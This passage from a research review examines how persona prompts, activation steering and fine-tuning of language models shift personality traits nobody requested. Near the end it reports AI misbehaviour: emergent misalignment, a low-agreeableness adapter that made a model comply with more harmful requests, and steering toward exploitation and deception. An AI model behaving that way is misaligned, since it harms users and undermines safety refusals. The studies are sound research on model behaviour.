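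Labels such as "economist" contain no trait words. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned occupations, moods, political positions and personality profiles to five open-weight models. They checked the models' questionnaire answers, essays, social media posts and conversations for characteristics the prompts hadn't requested. GPT-4o classified the free text, and its agreement with human annotation of 100 examples was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

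These are the main side effects for Qwen 2.5 32B, whose results the researchers consider representative:

| Assigned persona | Unrequested characteristics |
|---|---|
| Economist | more introverted |
| Pilot, actor, nurse, CEO or sales assistant | extraverted |
| Sad, compared with happy | more introverted, less conscientious, less open |
| Economically right-wing, compared with left-wing | less agreeable |
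| Socially authoritarian, compared with libertarian | less agreeable |

The sad persona fits an evaluative factor best, since three traits moved together towards their unfavourable poles. But sadness is close to the depression facet of neuroticism, and neurotic people also tend to be less extraverted, conscientious and open. A stereotype about economists explains the economist persona better than evaluation does, because being an economist is not obviously worse than being a pilot.

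When neither the prompt nor a stereotype suggested otherwise, the models were happy, agreeable, conscientious and open. This default was surprisingly steady. Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if the classification is always the same and 1 if it is evenly split. In Qwen, the entropy of the personality traits was 0.15 when the persona was an occupation and 0.25 when it was a personality profile. Entropy was also lower for occupations in the other four models. The models had trouble staying antagonistic or careless when asked to. A steady default doesn't show that traits are correlated, because if every persona is agreeable and conscientious, there is little variation for the two traits to share.

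### Factor analyses with other respondents

Psychologists established the Big Five partly by factor analysis, which looks for common factors behind many answers. Tom Sühr and colleagues questioned whether this works for language models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). They found that models' answers don't reproduce the structure expected in human answers, according to a summary in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* by Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026). De Winter's five clean components are consistent with this finding, because the correlations among them differ from the human ones.

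In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) gave 310 GPT-4 characters biographies, with occupations matched to the census for England and Wales. Each character rated itself on 1,710 adjectives, a much wider range of descriptions than the BFI-10 uses. Six factors explained 19.7% of the variance, close to the 20.2% in the human study they were replicating. Three were coherent: dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness. A conscientiousness factor appeared only when they extracted seven factors.

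No single factor dominates these results, but the method would tend to hide one. Mercer and colleagues rotated the factors, which spreads the variance of a large first factor over several smaller ones. They also standardised each character's answers, which removes differences in how strongly characters agree with adjectives in general. The factors therefore don't simply reflect agreement, but their individual sizes, about 2% to 4%, are little evidence for or against an evaluative factor. The researchers had to drop "sadistic", "murderous" and "homicidal" because every character gave the same answer for them. As with de Winter's personas, the population had too few villains for a full test.

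Plisiecki and colleagues found a dominant dimension, but they compared 50 different models answering without a persona. The first principal component of scores from 45 questionnaires accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for 12.0%. Models high on the first component agreed more with items about emotional overwhelm and friendship at work, and less with items about impulsivity and loneliness. The component therefore doesn't only reflect a tendency to agree, which would raise agreement with every kind of item. Nor does it purely reflect how desirable the items are, since overwhelm and loneliness are both undesirable.

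Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties of their meaning. Socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively with the component, and items about inner experience positively. The component seems to combine how desirable a model's answers are with how readily it claims feelings and sensations, but the six properties explained only 22% of the differences between items. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, their answers differed less on items about inner speech, imagery and empathy. A persona may therefore remove some of the differences between models, and the 47.1% may not hold across personas within a model.

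The choice of questions could matter too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 240 items for an instrument designed for language models, and found five factors, including deference, verbosity and boldness. Together they explained 31.2% of the variance, and the strongest correlation between any two was 0.38. Single answers are noisier than whole questionnaire scores, so this percentage isn't comparable with Plisiecki's. But the modest correlations suggest that one factor need not dominate when language models describe themselves.

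## Whether steering and fine-tuning separate traits better than prompts

The wording of a persona prompt could be causing the leakage. Researchers can also change a trait by editing a model's internal activations while it runs, or by training its weights. If making a model more agreeable in either of these ways also makes it more conscientious, the adjectives in a prompt can't be the reason, but the example texts that the researchers used to define agreeableness could be.

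### How steering with a trait vector works

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Activation steering relies on finding the direction in which this point moves when the text expresses more of a trait.

*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) finds such directions by comparing responses that are high and low in a trait within the same situation, then combining the differences across many situations. Matching the situations matters because the difference would otherwise also reflect what the responses were about. The result is a trait vector v. To steer the model, researchers add the vector to the activations x at a chosen layer:

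x′ = x + kv

A positive k should raise the trait and a negative k should lower it. *Persona vectors* applies the technique to evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and other researchers have applied it to the Big Five. They usually measure the overlap between two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

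The two main steering studies below took their examples from a dataset that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *BIG5-CHAT*. To build it, Li, Liu and colleagues trained text generators on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the writers' Big Five scores, then used the generators to write pairs of replies to the same message, one high and one low on a single trait. This method avoids adjective lists, but the traits are still correlated. Agreeable people tend to be conscientious, so their posts probably express some conscientiousness too, and a steering vector for agreeableness could capture it.

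### Perpendicular vectors that still move other traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim published the fullest steering results in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026). They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B up and down on each Big Five trait, using neutral prompts, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores under upward steering minus those under downward steering, after they made the five steering vectors exactly perpendicular.

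| Model | Steered trait | Extra. | Agree. | Consc. | Neur. | Open. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Extraversion | **+3.0** | +1.3 | −0.4 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| | Agreeableness | +2.4 | **+3.7** | +2.8 | −3.1 | +2.9 |
| | Conscientiousness | −1.1 | +2.6 | **+2.9** | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| | Neuroticism | −1.6 | −3.1 | −2.5 | **+3.3** | −1.4 |
| | Openness | +3.0 | +2.7 | +1.9 | −3.0 | **+2.9** |
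| Ministral 8B | Extraversion | **+3.3** | +3.0 | +2.1 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| | Agreeableness | +2.2 | **+2.8** | +0.6 | −2.3 | +2.0 |
| | Conscientiousness | +0.7 | +2.0 | **+2.4** | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| | Neuroticism | −1.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | **−0.1** | −0.5 |
| | Openness | +2.7 | +2.8 | +2.3 | −2.5 | **+3.1** |

Off-target traits moved about 70% as far as the target in both models, compared with about 30% for GPT-4.1 with trait prompts. The 70% figure leaves out Ministral's neuroticism vector, which didn't move its target. Of the 40 off-target changes, 38 had the sign that an evaluative factor predicts. Both exceptions were in Llama, where conscientiousness and extraversion moved in opposite directions. GPT-3.5's conscientious characters and GPT-4's invented people showed the same opposition, so it isn't specific to one way of inducing a trait.

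If a single factor drove all the traits, they would always change in the same proportions. The best-fitting fixed proportions reproduce about 88% of the squared changes in Llama's matrix and 94% in Ministral's, compared with 60% in GPT-4.1's. If the traits were fully independent and the target changes were equal, the figure would be 20%. By this measure, steering separates traits much worse than prompting does.

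But the scoring probably exaggerates the leakage. The changes caused by the openness vectors are all multiples of 1/10, whichever trait is measured. For conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors, they are nearly all multiples of 1/9, and for extraversion and neuroticism vectors, of 1/8. The denominators match the number of questions about the steered trait in the 44-item Big Five Inventory. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have rated all five traits from answers to questions about only the steered trait.

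If so, the effect of the openness vector on conscientiousness is a guess about someone's diligence, based on what they said about art and ideas. A halo effect in the judge's ratings could produce the evaluative signs by itself. The steered text also became less fluent. After the researchers made the vectors perpendicular, Llama's fluency score for low openness was 2.8, compared with 3.8 in their earlier work. Garbled answers could easily look careless as well as unimaginative.

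The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also uneven, because that model is far more capable and its scores came from a full questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues found that a small model separated traits poorly under prompts too. Scoring Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B on the full questionnaire under both prompting and steering would show how much of the difference comes from steering.

### Why perpendicular vectors can have similar effects

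Bhandari and colleagues report that the trait vectors overlapped substantially before correction. Two partial corrections left maximum cosines of 0.47 and 0.53 between vectors. The strictest correction reduced all the cosines to zero while changing the vectors as little as possible, and kept 0.83 to 0.94 of each vector's original signal. If those figures are cosines between the old and new vectors, and all pairs overlapped equally, the original overlap was roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

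Removing it had little effect on behaviour. Averaged over the five vectors, the largest off-target change fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral.

Two perpendicular trait vectors can both contain a general shift towards good, just as someone walking northeast and someone walking northwest move at right angles but both get further north. Five perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length √5, and each has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with that sum. If the five original vectors (with neuroticism reversed) all had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each would have a cosine of about 0.77 with their sum. In that case, the strict correction would weaken the shared component by about 40% but couldn't remove it.

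The effect of steering on the text also depends on the later layers. As a rough approximation, suppose they express trait j according to how far the activations lie along some direction rⱼ. Steering with vector vᵢ then changes trait j by k(rⱼ · vᵢ). Making the trait vectors perpendicular sets vⱼ · vᵢ to zero, but rⱼ · vᵢ may still be nonzero, so steering trait i can still change trait j. In practice, later layers also combine activations in ways that no single direction can capture.

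Another correction, which took the vectors in sequence and removed from each whatever it shared with the earlier ones, gave one surprisingly selective result. Llama's conscientiousness vector came out reversed, so steering "up" lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points. Extraversion rose by 2.3, but agreeableness, neuroticism and openness moved by no more than 0.2. Nearly all of the evaluative leakage disappeared, but the opposition between conscientiousness and extraversion remained. If the researchers processed the traits in the order of their tables, this correction removed only the conscientiousness vector's overlap with openness. It didn't work in Ministral, where the conscientiousness vector still changed agreeableness by 2.2 points.

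Some other steering methods also use perpendicular vectors to try to control traits separately. *PERSONA* (2026) extracts vectors it describes as orthogonal for the high and low poles of the Big Five, then adds and subtracts them to build characters. The geometry above shows why perpendicular vectors aren't enough for separate control. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steers with narrower internal features instead of whole trait vectors. It predicts that changing one trait will affect others, but leaves open how large the effect will be.

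### Steering several traits at once

A user may also want a character that is extraverted but unkind, which requires steering two traits at once. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) addresses how vectors can interfere with each other when used together. Each vector comes from a classifier trained to distinguish high-trait activations from low-trait ones, and each acts at a different layer. The first vector changes the activations that later layers receive, so a second vector trained on unsteered activations may no longer point in a useful direction.

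The method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, trains the vectors one after another. The training examples for each new vector include activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts, so the classifier has to find a direction that works whether or not the other traits have changed.

They tested it on Llama 3 8B by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness. The model answered the 44 questionnaire items in short sentences, and GPT-4 scored them. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes less coherent, to measure how much the method degraded the model's writing.

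| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

If a purely evaluative factor had driven the changes, extraversion would have fallen along with agreeableness, because two of the three intended changes were unfavourable. Instead, extraversion rose by 0.70 points, the smallest of the three changes, though it also had the least room to move.

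The result provides much less evidence of whether steering leaks into traits that nobody steered. Hoppe and colleagues report minimal interference with conscientiousness and openness, but they show the scores only in a radar chart without printed values. One of their sample answers also gives reason to doubt the openness scores. When asked whether it has few artistic interests, the steered model calls itself "a total diva" who has to be the star of the show, and GPT-4 has to score openness from this display of extraversion.

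They measure interference by the cosine between trait vectors, shown in heat maps, also without printed values. Vectors trained separately overlapped, especially those for extraversion and openness, and sequential training reduced the overlap. Low cosines may well explain why the vectors worked better together, but Bhandari's results show that low cosines don't guarantee separate effects on behaviour. Steering with classifiers may also be less dependable than these results suggest. In small Llama models, *The Steerable Self* found that adding activation vectors gave the most consistent control, while steering with probes, the same kind of classifier, was unreliable.

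### Fine-tuning on human-like text

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the trait doesn't depend on an intervention at every step. Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3 on their dialogues, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate replies with the desired trait level. DPO trains it to make those replies more likely relative to ones at the opposite level.

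Training shifted the target traits only slightly more than prompting did. With prompts, the 70B model averaged 5.0 on the Big Five Inventory when the trait was set high and 1.6 when it was set low. After supervised fine-tuning, the averages were 5.0 and 1.3.

The researchers also compared the correlations between traits with those in people's answers to a longer questionnaire. The trained models, particularly those with supervised fine-tuning, came closer to the human correlations than the prompted models did. This makes them more realistic, but it isn't evidence that they separate traits, because the human correlations have the signs that an evaluative factor predicts. It's also unclear whether training increased or reduced leakage, since the prompted models' correlations could have been too weak or too strong.

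This comparison still partly relies on prompting, because the trained models received an instruction naming the trait and its level, but they had learned from examples what that instruction should mean.

Li and colleagues also tested the 70B model on mathematics, social reasoning, common sense, general knowledge and avoiding false statements. The table gives the average benchmark score with the trait set high minus the average with it set low.

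| Trait | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +1.2 | −1.1 | −12.7 |
| Agreeableness | +3.1 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +6.0 | +4.0 | +10.9 |
| Neuroticism | −12.7 | −2.5 | −20.6 |
| Openness | +0.3 | +1.6 | −1.7 |

If favourable characters are better at everything, the difference should be negative for neuroticism and positive for the other four traits. The prompted model fits this pattern, though its difference for openness is tiny. With supervised fine-tuning, extraversion doesn't fit the pattern. With DPO, only conscientiousness and neuroticism fit it.

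The choice of training method mattered more than whether the model was trained or prompted. The average absolute difference was 4.7 points with prompts, 2.5 with supervised fine-tuning and 9.5 with DPO. On mathematics, the highly neurotic character scored 29.1 with a prompt and 22.1 after DPO, but 59.4 after supervised fine-tuning, almost the same as the original model's 59.8. High neuroticism therefore doesn't have to reduce mathematical ability.

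### Adapters trained to leave other traits alone

*Persona Cartography* (2026) tried more deliberately to separate the traits. Its researchers trained ten low-rank adapters, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. These adapters are small sets of weight changes that the researchers could add to a model, scale up or combine. A written description of the desired character guided the training and included an explicit instruction not to vary on the other four traits.

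In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than any other, but their effects were not fully independent. The larger change in the target trait counts against a pure evaluative factor that affects every trait equally. The ranking doesn't show whether the smaller changes went in the direction an evaluative factor would predict, and the spider charts of off-target scores have no printed values. The researchers mention one possible reason for the off-target changes, which is that the model that wrote the training examples may associate the traits with each other. If it associates conscientiousness with kindness, some kindness will get into the examples despite the instruction.

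Combining adapters provided a stronger test. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion, each trait ended up close to where its own adapter would have put it alone. If the adapters had changed only an evaluative factor, the favourable and unfavourable changes would have largely cancelled out. The other three traits were harder to predict from the adapters' separate results.

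The study also included a control adapter, trained in the same way but designed not to vary on any of the five traits. When a user wrongly objected to an answer, the control still changed how often the model apologised, almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Comparing a trait adapter only with the original model would therefore count some general effects of training as leakage. Subtracting the control's scores would give a better estimate of leakage. The steering studies could use a similar control, such as adding a random vector of the same length.

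In another test, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. This case is unusual because the trait's description and its evaluation as good or bad predict different behavior. The researchers' definition of agreeableness includes compliance, so a less agreeable model might be expected to refuse more, while a generally worse model might be expected to refuse less. But the definition also includes altruism, and a loss of concern for other people would explain the result without a general good-versus-bad factor.

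In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues compared example-based prompting, fine-tuning and steering in one framework, using a dataset balanced between high-trait and low-trait responses. A similar design that scored all five traits under each method would allow a direct comparison of leakage, which the studies above don't allow.

### A direction for good and bad

There is some direct evidence that models represent evaluation internally. *Intrinsic Guardrails* maps the directions for the Big Five, the dark triad and behaviours such as evil and sycophancy, and introduces a Semantic Valence Vector meant to isolate how socially good or bad something is. The paper is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow and apparently harmless data makes it behave harmfully in many other situations. Interventions on the model showed that the evil and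 valence directions act as guardrails against this.

An evaluative factor would need a direction that tracks good and bad and has causal effects, but the existence of such a direction doesn't show that it controls the traits. As in the mixture described earlier, a model could have a valence direction and separate directions for sociability and orderliness, with trait vectors containing different amounts of each.

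Leakage during training could also come from overlap between particular features, without any shared direction. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues argue that the features a model stores overlap, so training that strengthens one also strengthens others in proportion to their similarity to it. If so, increasing anxiety should mainly affect similar features such as distrust, which matches Chittem and colleagues' list of the largest changes, whereas an evaluative factor would also affect unrelated traits.

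The results of steering the dark traits fit the narrower account better. *Exploitation Without Deception* scored exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity separately in short scenarios. Steering increased exploitation without a matching increase in deception, whereas a general "bad" factor should have raised both. The scenarios include only three items for exploitation and two for deception, but the study also tested the model in a separate game where it could mislead a trusting partner.

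Researchers could test whether a shared sense of good and bad causes the leakage between Big Five traits. They could remove the valence direction from all five trait vectors, then steer each trait and score the others on their own questions. If the explanation is right, removing the direction should reduce leakage much more than making the vectors perpendicular did.
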